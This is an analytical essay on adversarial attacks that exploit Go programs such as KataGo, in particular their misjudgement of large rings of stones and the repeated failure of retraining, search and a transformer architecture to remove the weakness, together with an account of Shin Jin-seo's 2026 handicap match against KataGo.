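*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* was first titled *Go has been un-solved*. Commenters objected that a game is solved only when someone has worked out the result of perfect play. Nobody has done this for full-size Go, and Wu believes the largest board with a rigorous solution is about five by five. The original title used the word loosely, as people in AI sometimes do when they say chess is solved and mean that programs reliably beat people at it. The author agreed to rename the post.

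The new title depends on what "superhuman" means. The author judges by match results, regardless of where the winner's knowledge came from. KataGo isn't superhuman by this standard, because a human with the right preparation beats it repeatedly. The standard has to be about winning regularly, since the author also notes that everyone agreed the era of human dominance was over despite Lee Sedol's one win against AlphaGo.

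Other commenters used "superhuman" to describe KataGo's strength in ordinary play. One newcomer to Go asked whether Pelrine had beaten a weakened version, since KataGo had searched less deeply against him than in some of the researchers' tests. Someone replied that KataGo was still strongly superhuman at that setting, "unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness".

Both uses are reasonable, and the researchers have since changed their wording to allow for both. Gleave told Scientific American that his team now says "typically superhuman". Wu says in the same article that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Under Wu's distinction, the post's title is true of worst-case robustness but false of average-case performance. Neither reading implies anything about how strong later programs will become.

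### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo won two of three games against KataGo in Seoul. The Korea Times calls this the first official series a human has won against KataGo under the match's handicap format.

| Game | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won when Shin resigned after 245 moves |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points after 290 moves |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points after 221 moves |

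Shin had two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move. KataGo also received only half a point of compensation for moving second, instead of the seven and a half or so that would be fair in an even game. Together these gave Shin a head start of about 18 points. He says in Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that he chose the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" and three stones would have made him the favourite.

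Shin had five hours per game. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and ran on four consumer graphics cards, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다*. It also had to stop computing while Shin was thinking, as Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports. KataGo was still strong under these limits. Korea JoongAng Daily writes that it could reportedly evaluate 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If "variations" means visits, that is about 50 times the 512 visits at which Wang and colleagues already considered an older network strongly superhuman.

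#### How Shin won

Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. In the first game, KataGo's second move was one he had never seen. He estimated that it gave up about a point, but it made his month of preparation useless. According to Morse, Shin took the move as a sign that KataGo would play to exploit him. He became too defensive, then too aggressive, and lost a fight.

The second game began with a memorised sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. Later, Shin cut a large white group in two and came out of the fight ahead. He says in Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026) that he was leading by seven or eight points at the time but couldn't tell how good his position was, and that he would have played more safely if he had known. In the third game he kept the position quiet and gave up only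 about seven points of his head start.

#### Whether he used an exploit

Morse, who analysed the games for his viewers, says that the ring attack "was not at all part of how Shin Jinseo won". In his view it wouldn't have worked anyway, because KataGo's developers have trained it on the obvious versions. (Tseng and colleagues still beat a 2024 network with a variant, so less obvious versions may have survived.)

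Yangcheng Evening News identifies the opening of the second game as the flying dagger, a notoriously complicated sequence that the Chinese professional Mi Yuting made famous. In a 2023 comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang listed the sequence among the known weaknesses of Go programs, but added that developers had since introduced countermeasures, so it no longer gave anyone a consistent way to beat KataGo. Shin seems to have used it for something other than exploiting that weakness. Morse says that Shin had memorised KataGo's own answers and played them correctly, and none of the match reports describes a blunder by KataGo there.

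Shin did make use of KataGo's habits. He told Seoul Shinmun that he built his defensive plan around KataGo always playing the move it rates best. Even when it is behind, it doesn't take the desperate risks that a human would. KataGo has a mode for handicap games that makes it more aggressive, but according to Morse the organisers had turned this down. Knowing these habits helped Shin protect a lead he already had. He says defending would hardly be enough in an even game, which humans couldn't win even if all of humanity made it their goal.

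Shin's approach has little in common with an adversarial policy. Shin, the best player in the world, needed two extra stones and still lost a game. Pelrine, a strong amateur, used the ring attack to beat a KataGo-based bot that had nine extra stones. The two men faced different versions on different hardware, but that can't account for a gap this large. Pelrine's games tested worst-case robustness, whereas Shin's match was closer to a test of average-case performance.

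#### What the match implies about a ceiling

Three games are too few for Shin's result to show that KataGo has levelled off, even though some analysts had suggested before the match that a human might need six stones. Two wins in three are compatible with a true win rate between about 9% and 99%. Shin had never won with two stones in practice, even against weaker and faster settings, and he told The Korea Times that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with that handicap. The commentator Park Jung-sang, a top-ranked professional, credits ten years of training with AI for the result and thinks even three stones would have been difficult without it. If he is right, the gap may have narrowed because people improved.

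KataGo may also have little room left to improve. Morse thinks it is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, based on games between top programs, where mistakes are often worth a fraction of a point. Such games wouldn't reveal a blind spot that the programs share, and his estimate applies only to a perfect opponent who doesn't know where KataGo goes wrong. An opponent who does know can win by far more, as the attacking program did. But if Morse is roughly right about ordinary play, KataGo's gains will have to shrink as it approaches perfect play, and the same would be true of a program that handled rings correctly.

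## Whether the Go blunder shows shallow competence

Competence is shallow when it rests on patterns that usually work rather than on a concept that works in every case. According to Premise 2, KataGo's competence is shallow in this sense. David Wu, KataGo's creator, gives the most specific account of what went wrong. He thinks the network learned a way of judging groups that is right for nearly every shape in ordinary games but wrong for large rings.

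### Wu's diagnosis

KataGo's network is convolutional. It processes the board in dozens of steps, and at each step it updates the numbers stored at a point using only that point and its eight neighbours. Apart from some summary figures that KataGo pools across the whole board, information travels one point per step. A long group can stretch across half the board, so the network has to pass partial counts along the stones to work out how many liberties the group has.

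Wu suggests that, roughly speaking, the network takes the count arriving at each stone from one side, adds that stone's own liberties and passes the sum on to the other side. Suppose five black stones, A to E, stand in a row, surrounded by white stones except at three empty points, next to A, C and E.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own liberties | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Count arriving from the left | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
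| Count arriving from the right | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The total is correct at every stone. The same procedure works for a group that branches like a tree, because the counting stops at the end of each branch.

Suppose a square ring of 16 stones, five to a side, also has three liberties, each touching a different stone. If one stone and the stone directly opposite it have no liberties of their own, then after 8 steps the counts reaching the first stone from the two directions have covered the ring once between them. The total is 3, which is correct. But the counts carry no record of where they started, so they keep going round the ring, and the total rises to 6 after 16 steps, 9 after 24 and 12 after 32. A group with three liberties may be close to capture, but this one now looks as safe as a group with twelve.

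The correct definition avoids this by collecting points instead of adding up numbers. If *E(s)* is the set of empty points next to a stone *s*, then the liberties of a group *G* are

$$\text{liberties}(G) = \left|\,\bigcup_{s \in G} E(s)\,\right|$$

and each point counts once, whatever shape the group has. Wu compares the network's supposed mistake to a common programming error. A program that walks through a set of connected points needs a list of the points it has already visited, or it will go round any loop forever. Leaving out the list makes the program simpler and saves memory, and the program still gives the right answer for any shape without a loop.

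This account is a conjecture. In early 2023 Wu said he was more than 70% confident that the main reason was convolution combined with a shortage of rings in the training data, even if he had the details wrong. He had no direct evidence for the counting procedure.

At least one detail of Wu's account probably needs adjusting. Wang and colleagues note that a hand-written algorithm already gives KataGo's network the liberty counts, because Go programs sometimes failed to see that a very large group was about to be captured. The network therefore probably misjudges whether the group can survive, which also depends on eyes and the next several moves, rather than simply miscounting liberties. Wu's account allows for this, since a count of eyes could go round a ring just as a count of liberties could. In one of Pelrine's wins against the bot on KGS, the ring still had several liberties when it could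 no longer escape, so a correct liberty count alone would not have saved it.

### What happens when the ring is broken

If Wu's account is right, the error should depend only on the ring. He tested this by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. He broke the ring but kept the stones inside it surrounded, which is possible because two groups can cut each other at a diagonal without either one getting out. This consistently removed the misjudgement. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties lay outside it or between the ring and the stones inside.

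Wang and colleagues built closely matched pairs of positions. They constructed one pair by hand, in which swapping the colours of two adjacent stones completes or breaks the ring but leaves the score, the liberty counts, the life or death of every stone and the best next moves unchanged. A second pair comes from a real game against KataGo, where changing the colour of one stone alters the score by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo's network evaluate the two boards in each pair very differently, although a person who understood the position would evaluate them almost identically.

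The researchers also looked inside the network, where each layer has 256 channels and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Two channels at layer 26, of about 40, differed strongly across the whole board between the two boards of a pair. The same two channels stood out when the researchers gave a single ring position to both the original network and a later one that had trained on rings. The difference between boards was fainter in a third pair, where the ring was safe anyway. It disappeared in a control pair, where the ring was already broken and the researchers moved an irrelevant stone.

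These results make it hard to doubt that the ring itself causes the error, but they are much weaker evidence of how it does so. Wang and colleagues warn that the problem may not originate in the two channels, because the original and retrained networks begin to differ in earlier layers. Any procedure that fails on rings could produce the same results, whether or not it counts anything twice.

Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo also misjudge rings. Their developers trained them independently, so the error isn't specific to KataGo's training run. But all of these programs combine convolutional networks with self-play, so comparing them can't show which of the two is responsible. Convolution is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Tseng and colleagues later found the weakness in a program built on a transformer, a different type of network. The other half of Wu's explanation, that rings are too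 rare in training for the correct method to be worth learning, would apply to either type.

### The case for shallowness

The capture rule in Go doesn't depend on a group's shape, so a beginner who understands it can apply it to a ring of stones with little or no further teaching. KataGo's network still misjudged rings after tens of millions of games.

If Wu is right, the network learned a concept that differs from the real one but agrees with it almost everywhere in normal play. Testing it on more ordinary games would rarely reveal the difference. Some researchers had the same worry about image classifiers. Buckner (2020), a philosopher, quotes an early paper on adversarial examples in which researchers feared that such networks were only "a Potemkin village", an impressive front that works on naturally occurring data but has nothing solid behind it.

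Like rings, ladders are simple, but Go programs have failed to learn them reliably. A ladder is a chase in which each side has only one sensible move at a time, and it runs diagonally across the board until it hits the edge or other stones. It is often the first tactic beginners learn. Wang and colleagues report that Go programs struggle to tell early who will win a ladder, even when they search thousands of positions per move. KataGo handles ladders well because its developers wrote a separate module that works them out and gives the network the answer.

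KataGo gets its liberty counts from similar hand-written code, but the network still made mistakes when it played without search. Before the attacking program switched to rings, it often won because KataGo had filled one of a large group's last two liberties to keep two groups connected. So some of what looks like KataGo's understanding of basic tactics is code that people wrote because the network hadn't learned the tactics well enough.

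The comparison with beginners is uneven, though. Someone can explain the rule to a beginner, who also has years of experience with fences, loops and enclosed spaces. KataGo's network started from random numbers, and nobody can explain anything to it. The number of games it needed shows that it learns inefficiently, but a slow learner can still end up with the right concept. The fact that KataGo still had the wrong concept after all those games is better evidence of shallowness.

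### How far the gap extends

The main reply is that the gap is small. KataGo has no trouble with the little rings of stones around a single eye, which appear in practically every game and take only a few layers to recognise. The large rings that do cause trouble are rare. According to Wu, a notable case comes up in top professional play only once every few years, and it tends to make the Go news.

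One early sceptic of Wu's account pointed out that KataGo solves other life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu answered that this supported his account, because if KataGo can judge enclosed liberties in every other setting and fails only when a large ring is present, the ring must cause the failure. The failure therefore doesn't show that KataGo has no grasp of life and death, since a network with none would fail at the other problems too.

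Even the faulty procedure is more than a collection of memorised positions. If the network passes counts along the stones, the procedure gives the right answer for a branching group of any size or shape, including shapes that never occurred in training. It is a general method with an unstated condition, like a formula that holds only for right triangles. Someone who uses such a formula without knowing the condition lacks part of the concept but can still solve many new problems with it.

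So the Go evidence supports premise 2 for rings, and to some extent for ladders and crowded groups. It doesn't support the broader claim that KataGo's competence is shallow throughout, because that claim wouldn't explain its success in other unfamiliar positions.

### Performance and competence

A system can fail at a task even though it has the knowledge the task requires. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies a distinction from cognitive science. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when someone tests it. (Performance here means any observed behaviour, not an average over many games.)

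Firestone's examples come from infants and animals. Babies may drop their toys only because they control their hands poorly, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists show them puppet shows, they stare longer at objects that float than at objects that rest on something, which suggests that they expect unsupported things to fall. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language. Nim, by contrast, still never learned the grammar, only some words and short phrases, which made it more reasonable to conclude that he lacked the competence.

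Machines have constraints of their own. Some image classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". This is less absurd than it looks, because they must choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer "none of these". When Firestone and a colleague asked people to label such patterns from a similar list, the participants picked the machine's label more often than they would have by chance.

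It is hard to think of a constraint that could be keeping KataGo from using knowledge of rings. It receives the exact position of every stone, can play any legal move, and was trained to win at Go. Lack of time doesn't explain the failure either, because KataGo still loses most games at ten million visits per move. Its estimate of who is winning is also wrong, so it isn't judging the position correctly and then choosing a bad move. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, a recent guide to testing AI systems, cites Firestone's distinction along with evidence that extra demands in a task can mask a model's abilities. The ring positions make no such demands, so by Firestone's standard, KataGo's failure with rings resembles Nim's failure with grammar.

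Another of KataGo's failures looks more like a lapse in performance. Wang and colleagues built a position in which Black has several unconnected columns of stones and can always win by following a simple rule. Whenever White plays between two columns, Black connects them. Otherwise, Black connects any two that are still apart. When KataGo played this position against itself, Black lost 40% of the time. The researchers suspect that KataGo has difficulty following the rule over many moves without a single slip. As an illustration, a program that found the right reply 99% of the time would still fail in about 39% of its games (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) if each game required 50 such replies in a row.

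Firestone also describes a machine failure that he considers deep. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to recognise relations between shapes. The networks easily learned whether two shapes touched and whether one enclosed the other, but they performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Networks of this kind may therefore fail to learn one simple relation while learning another that seems no easier, so a real gap in KataGo's knowledge of rings is a poor guide to the rest of its knowledge.

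### Predictive features and artefacts

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they use real patterns in the data that people can't see. Many researchers had first taken these examples to be quirks, caused by noise in the training data or by the huge number of possible images.

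They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. Suppose there are two classes, and write the correct label *y* as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of *y · f(x)* is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change *δ* to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

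A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, so the classifier will use non-robust features too.

Their main experiment isolates these features. They altered each image in a training set very slightly so that an existing classifier assigned it to a different class, then gave it that class as its label. To a person, the new set looks like the old pictures with wrong labels. They trained a second classifier only on this set, and it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images. Only the slight alterations connected the pictures to their new labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also help to classify normal images. Buckner reports an objection that information about the correct labels had leaked from the first classifier into the second. Ilyas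 and colleagues accept that this happened but reply that only the non-robust features could have carried that information.

The Go blunder fits the definition given by Ilyas and colleagues, though loosely, because the attacker plays moves instead of altering pixels. Suppose the network's assessment of whether the most important group in a game is safe is right 999 times in 1,000, scoring +1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong. The average is 0.999 − 0.001 = 0.998, so the assessment is extremely useful. If an attacker then chooses the positions and the assessment is wrong in 97 games out of 100, roughly how often KataGo lost, the average becomes 0.03 − 0.97 = −0.94. Ilyas and colleagues also expect attacks to work across separately trained systems because they tend to learn the same features, and Go programs do share the error.

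An important difference between the cases is that the hidden patterns in images carry real information, while KataGo's mistake about rings does not. Buckner notes that when Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on data without these patterns, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate on normal images. A classifier that uses the patterns is therefore fragile partly because it has learned more than people can see. A correct method for judging rings would be at least as accurate as KataGo's in every position, and its only drawback would be the network capacity it used. People also decide which label is correct for a picture, while the rules of Go determine whether a group has been captured, so nobody can defend KataGo by saying that it detects something in the ring that people miss.

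Buckner's category of non-robust features that mix a reliable feature with a useless, unreliable one fits better. A better feature could always replace such a mixture without any loss, so he suggests treating these mixtures as unwanted artefacts. As Wu describes it, KataGo's judgement of groups mixes a sound count with the result of going round the ring again.

Buckner uses "artefact" to mean a systematic pattern that arises from the way an instrument processes what it measures. Lens flare, for example, can put a bright streak on a picture, but the camera still records the scene, and a photographer who knows what causes flare can predict it and correct for it. On this view, the ring blunder shows where KataGo's evaluations are unreliable without undermining the rest.

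One of his examples is the Fourier series, which approximates a curve by adding up sine waves. If the curve jumps suddenly from one level to another, the sum overshoots next to the jump, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower without removing it. For a curve that switches between −1 and +1, going from 5 sine waves to 125 cuts the mean squared error by a factor of 25, from about 0.04 to about 0.0016, but the overshoot stays at about 0.18. The example shows that a persistent flaw need not stop average performance from improving. It doesn't prove that the ring error is permanent, since a network isn't a Fourier series.

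Buckner proposes checking for artefacts by applying very different methods to the same data, since a pattern that they all find is more likely to be real. The Go programs that misjudge rings are too similar for their agreement to be strong evidence of a real pattern, and their judgment is already known to be wrong under the rules of Go. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes another possibility, "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of trained weights that don't depend on patterns in the data. The ring error can't be a bug in this sense, since separately trained programs have it too.

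### Human blind spots

People also make systematic mistakes. If an exploitable blind spot were enough to make competence shallow, human competence might be shallow too.

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial images can fool people. As Firestone describes it, they altered pictures to deceive several image classifiers at once. They put a model of the human retina in front of each classifier so that the alterations couldn't rely on details too fine for the eye. To make the classifiers call a cat a dog, the alterations had to add features that also look doglike to people. When people saw the altered cat only briefly, they tended to call it a dog.

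The brief exposure constrains people, and their mistake is one of performance in Firestone's sense, because they know what cats and dogs look like. KataGo gets rings wrong even with more than an hour to compute each move. The experiment shows that a method designed for machines can fool human vision, but it doesn't reveal a gap in human competence like KataGo's.

We can't conclude from this that people have no such gaps. The attacking program learned to beat KataGo by playing about a million games against stronger and stronger versions of it. None of those versions learned from its losses, and the attacker could query each one's network on any position. Nobody could attack a human Go player this way, but a million games against a frozen copy of Shin Jin-seo might reveal a losing habit. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", Buckner's term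 for scoring other minds against an inflated idea of what humans can do. Comparing KataGo's worst games, which took an enormous search to find, with an ordinary picture of how a sensible person plays comes close to doing this.

A real player who lost a huge ring of stones, however, would go over the game and watch for the trap next time, while the bot on KGS kept falling into Pelrine's trap. Some of this difference comes from the way people use KataGo. Its developers release it as a fixed network, and its search starts afresh with every game. A person who forgot each game overnight could also fall into the same trap every day, and nobody would call their understanding of Go shallow for that reason alone.

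The more telling difference between human players and KataGo is how much each has to learn after a loss. A player who recovers after one or two games must already have known what a capture is and failed to apply it to an odd shape. According to Wu, KataGo's network needs examples of nearly every variation and still gets some wrong. This need for examples, rather than the losses themselves, is the strongest evidence that the network lacks the concept. But it is evidence only about ring-shaped groups, and professionals still study KataGo's judgement of the groups that make up nearly all of their own games.

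## Whether training, search or a new architecture removes the weakness

According to premise 3, more development of the same kind won't give KataGo the concept it lacks. To test this, researchers have to try to train the weakness away and then attack the retrained network. The attack should be adaptive, meaning developed after the defence is in place. Otherwise the test shows only that the network can cope with an attack it has already seen.

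### KataGo's patch

David Wu, KataGo's creator, began training it on rings in December 2022. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he called this a "very early experiment". About 0.08% of self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack instead of from an empty board. Nobody told the network which moves were right. It played on from these positions against itself, and the result could depend on how well it judged the ring already on the board. As Go players online found other ring positions that KataGo got wrong, those were added to the training, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

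Even with this small dose, KataGo's policy and value had changed dramatically in many ring positions after two months and were still improving with each new network, according to a comment on *Go has been un-solved*. The patched networks learned to beat the original attacking program. But Wang and colleagues then trained that program further against the patched network of May 2023, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. It had won 97% against the unpatched network. The project page *Adversarial policies in Go* calls the patch partially successful and says that the passing attack, by contrast, was easy to stop.

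Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on later networks in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (AAAI 2025). By December 2023, KataGo had been training on rings for a year, but a retrained attacker still beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In February 2024, Wu added positions from that attacker's games to KataGo's training, and the same attacker won only 3% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. The researchers then trained the attacker from May 2023 against the new network. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

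This last round of training took 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day), or 0.7% of the roughly 41,500 it took to train KataGo's network. The share is 9% if the count includes all the earlier training that the attacker built on. The researchers stopped while the attacker was still improving, because games against a KataGo that searches deeply take so much computation.

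Wu isn't surprised that each patch leaves room for another attack. In a comment on FAR AI's *Beyond the Board*, he lists some ways fights over rings differ. The ring can be large or small and may or may not have an eye. The group inside can be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may be racing a group outside it to see which runs out of liberties first, and it may contain another ring. Ten such features with two options each would already give 1,024 kinds of fight. An attacker needs only one kind that KataGo misjudges, and has little reason to look for others once it finds one that wins. Training KataGo on the attacker's games then corrects its play in that kind of fight and perhaps a few similar ones.

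### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. They took an early version of the original attacking program, one that had not yet learned to use rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which they consider the network superhuman.

The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position. KataGo plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones. Normally KataGo could capture one stone back, but here the recapture would repeat an earlier position, so it's illegal. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. The mistake is hard to attribute to a lack of training or information, because KataGo trained under superko rules and its network receives a list of the moves they forbid. Letting the attacker capture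 the two stones wouldn't have gained KataGo anything under other rules either.

According to Wu, the attack works because KataGo's network misjudges a sequence that takes only two or three moves. He disagrees with a commenter on *Beyond the Board* who suspected that the attack pushed the disaster too far ahead for KataGo to detect. The network's output didn't change when Wu switched to a different version of the superko rule. The shape used in the attack also comes up in ordinary games, where it is usually harmless because the moves come in a different order. Wu's best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as safe and never learned the exception.

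The gift attack depends on a few moves that search can easily check, so it quickly becomes less effective as KataGo searches more. Training also stopped it. After Wu added positions from the attacker's games to the training data, the attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's patch used few ring positions, and people chose most of them by hand. Tseng and colleagues tested whether more numerous and varied examples would work better. They started with the original attacking program and the 2022 network it had beaten, and trained the two in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the network trained until it stopped getting better at beating the current attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved network. The network played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve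 its ordinary strength.

The network quickly learned to defend against each new attacker. It won more than 95% of its games against the latest one at 256 visits, but rarely reached 100%, even though these opponents played terrible Go by ordinary standards. It also kept beating the attackers from all earlier rounds.

The network kept losing to new attackers even though games from every earlier round stayed in its training data. Forgetting therefore can't explain why the weakness persisted, unlike in the commenter's picture of a network that defends one corner of the board at a time. All the attackers used rings, which differed in size, position and especially the group inside. A person would hardly notice the differences and could defend against every version by capturing the inner group in time. The network had to learn them more or less separately, so it was failing to generalise.

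The attacker from the last round beat the final network in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training the attacker, including the training it inherited from earlier rounds, took 26% as much computation as training the network.

The researchers also trained an attacker outside the arms race. They started it from the early version used for the gift attack, which had not learned to build rings, and never trained it against the networks from the intermediate rounds. It learned to build rings anyway. It builds a long one while leaving many of its own stones open to capture on the next move, and KataGo fills in its own last liberty instead of capturing them. This attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with only 5% as much computation as the network. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training didn't help. A second attacker, started from the fully trained original,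 won 91% at 512 visits and also stopped improving.

The arms race may have weakened the network in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final network lost 66% of its games against the network it had started from, a gap of about 115 Elo points. The researchers had accepted this risk in advance. They had also switched off several of KataGo's usual training techniques to keep the code simple, so the loss may not come from the attack games.

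### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

Wu thinks KataGo counts a ring's liberties repeatedly because its convolutional network passes information from one point to the next. In a transformer, every point can use information from every other point at each step. If convolution caused the weakness, a transformer might not have it.

Nobody had trained a strong transformer-based Go program through self-play, so Tseng and colleagues built one. They estimate that it plays at the level of the top professionals at 32,768 visits. It also played three games against two professionals and won two. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that it lost the other after misplaying a complicated corner pattern that has caused problems for other Go programs. It won the rematch, in which the professional agreed to avoid the pattern.

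The transformer misjudged rings too, even on boards as small as 11 by 11. The original attacking program, trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits.

This is good evidence that convolution isn't necessary for the weakness, but the transformer was small and was trained for only 563 GPU-days, under 3% of what the 2022 KataGo network had taken. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer might do better. They also mention a concurrent study in which a network mixing convolution with transformer layers was more robust on a set of ring positions than a purely convolutional network of similar size, though it still got some of them wrong. The type of network may affect how bad the weakness is without being its only cause.

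If the type of network isn't the cause, self-play is the likeliest remaining one, because both sides share the same blind spots.

### How much search helps

With unlimited time, search could follow every line to the end of the game, so the network's mistakes would not matter. The practical question is how much a realistic amount of extra search helps.

Raising the search from 4,096 to 65,536 visits, which is four doublings, cut the attacker's win rate against the May 2024 network from 75% to 56%. That is a gain of about 150 Elo points for the network, or fewer than 40 per doubling. According to KataGo's training site, doubling the speed is worth an estimated 150 to 250 points in games between KataGo networks. The comparison is rough, because the estimate comes from games with much less search, where each doubling may be worth more, but the difference is large. Tseng and colleagues also find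 that KataGo needs much more extra search to overcome the strongest attackers than to overcome a copy of itself.

Search works far better against some attacks than others. The gift attack and the attack that won 81% of games at 512 visits both weakened quickly as search deepened. The attacks that hold up best against deep search all use rings, but using rings doesn't guarantee that an attack will hold up, since the attack that won 81% uses them too.

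### What the defences achieved

The table shows how the main attacks did. The last column compares the attacker's training, including that of any earlier networks it built on, with the defender's.

| Defended network | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of defender's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
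| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Network after nine rounds | Last round's attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Network after nine rounds | Last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
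| Network after nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Network after nine rounds | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

A defender of premise 3 can point out that none of the defences held. Each time, researchers who could query the defended network trained an attacker that regularly beat it, nearly always with rings. Tseng and colleagues add that an amateur who took over at the critical moment could have stopped any of these attacks. An expert could carry out several of them by hand.

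*Beyond the Board* emphasises that beating the defended networks took more computation than beating the original KataGo. By Tseng and colleagues' count, the original attack took 2,223 GPU-days and the one against the May 2024 network took 3,671, about 65% more, for a lower win rate. But the computation used to train KataGo had nearly doubled in the meantime, so the attack went from 10% of its target's training computation to 9%. KataGo's light patch therefore did little to make attacks harder relative to the computation used in training.

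The nine rounds did more to protect the network. The last attacker took 7,337 GPU-days to train, over three times as many as the original, and still won less often. Attackers that skipped the earlier rounds used much less compute but failed against deep search. This suggests that more training against varied attacks adds some robustness. The last attacker's high total may partly reflect the method, though, since it includes eight rounds against earlier versions of the network, and nobody knows whether a better attacker would need them.

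Fixed attacks, by contrast, take little computation to stop. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the network to beat them. The bottleneck is finding new attacks to train on. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on a large enough collection, and they suggest looking for faster ways to produce varied attackers. They also suggest letting the defended program keep learning during an attack. The attackers above all had the advantage of facing a program that had stopped learning.

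So premise 3 holds for the methods people had tried by mid-2024, at the scale they tried them, but that doesn't mean the weakness is permanent. Nine rounds is a small number if there are thousands of kinds of ring fight, and nobody has measured how much harder successful attacks become after 50 or 500 rounds.

### Weaknesses that developers did cure

Developers have fixed several other blind spots in Go programs. Hand-written code handled ladders, one extra rule stopped the passing attack, and a few months of training stopped the gift attack.

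Wu's work on a famous Go problem shows what training can do when it has a single target. The problem is the 120th in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, and many players consider it the hardest ever composed. Its fights involve huge groups and strange shapes, and an early choice can matter 100 moves later. *Updates and a New Run*, on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm where KataGo began, reports that all earlier Go programs failed almost completely on the problem, including KataGo's June 2019 version.

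Wu trained KataGo on the problem for a week, using 28 graphics processors. About 70% of the self-play games started from the problem or from positions that could arise from it, and the rest were ordinary games that kept KataGo effective at normal play. He gave it the positions without the human solutions. It took until the last few days to rediscover one of the strangest human moves, which experts believe is part of the best line. By the end it had learned most of the human tactics and found apparent mistakes in some of the published analysis. It also suggested new moves in the main line. The best human solution had Black winning by 3 points, while KataGo estimated that White would win by 1 or 2.

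After this training, KataGo still misjudged a few lines badly, and in some lines it needed tens of thousands of search steps to find the right move. But without any change to its architecture, it had gone from handling the problem poorly to being useful to people who had studied it for years. Wu already suspected that the failure was part of a wider weakness in judging large fights and unusual shapes, and he asked whether there was a more general remedy than training on each problem separately.

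In this experiment 70% of games started from the target positions, almost 900 times the initial share in the ring patch. Those games all concerned one problem, while the ring patch covered a far larger family of positions. KataGo's failure to learn rings fully from so little training is weaker evidence about what such a network can learn than its failure after 18% of games in the nine-round experiment.

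Training a network on only one target can make it worse at others. KataGo's *Extra Networks* offers a network that trained for months only on 9-by-9 boards, including many positions that the main networks had misjudged. It is probably one of the strongest KataGo networks on that board size, but the page warns users not to expect it to be any good on other sizes, because it will have lost the ability to evaluate them.

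These fixes all had narrow targets. A ladder has an exact answer that a short program can compute. The gift attack uses one shape and a few moves, and problem 120 has one starting position. The ring weakness is broader. Wu can fix any particular ring position, just as he could fix problem 120, but an attacker can choose another.

### KataGo's networks since 2024

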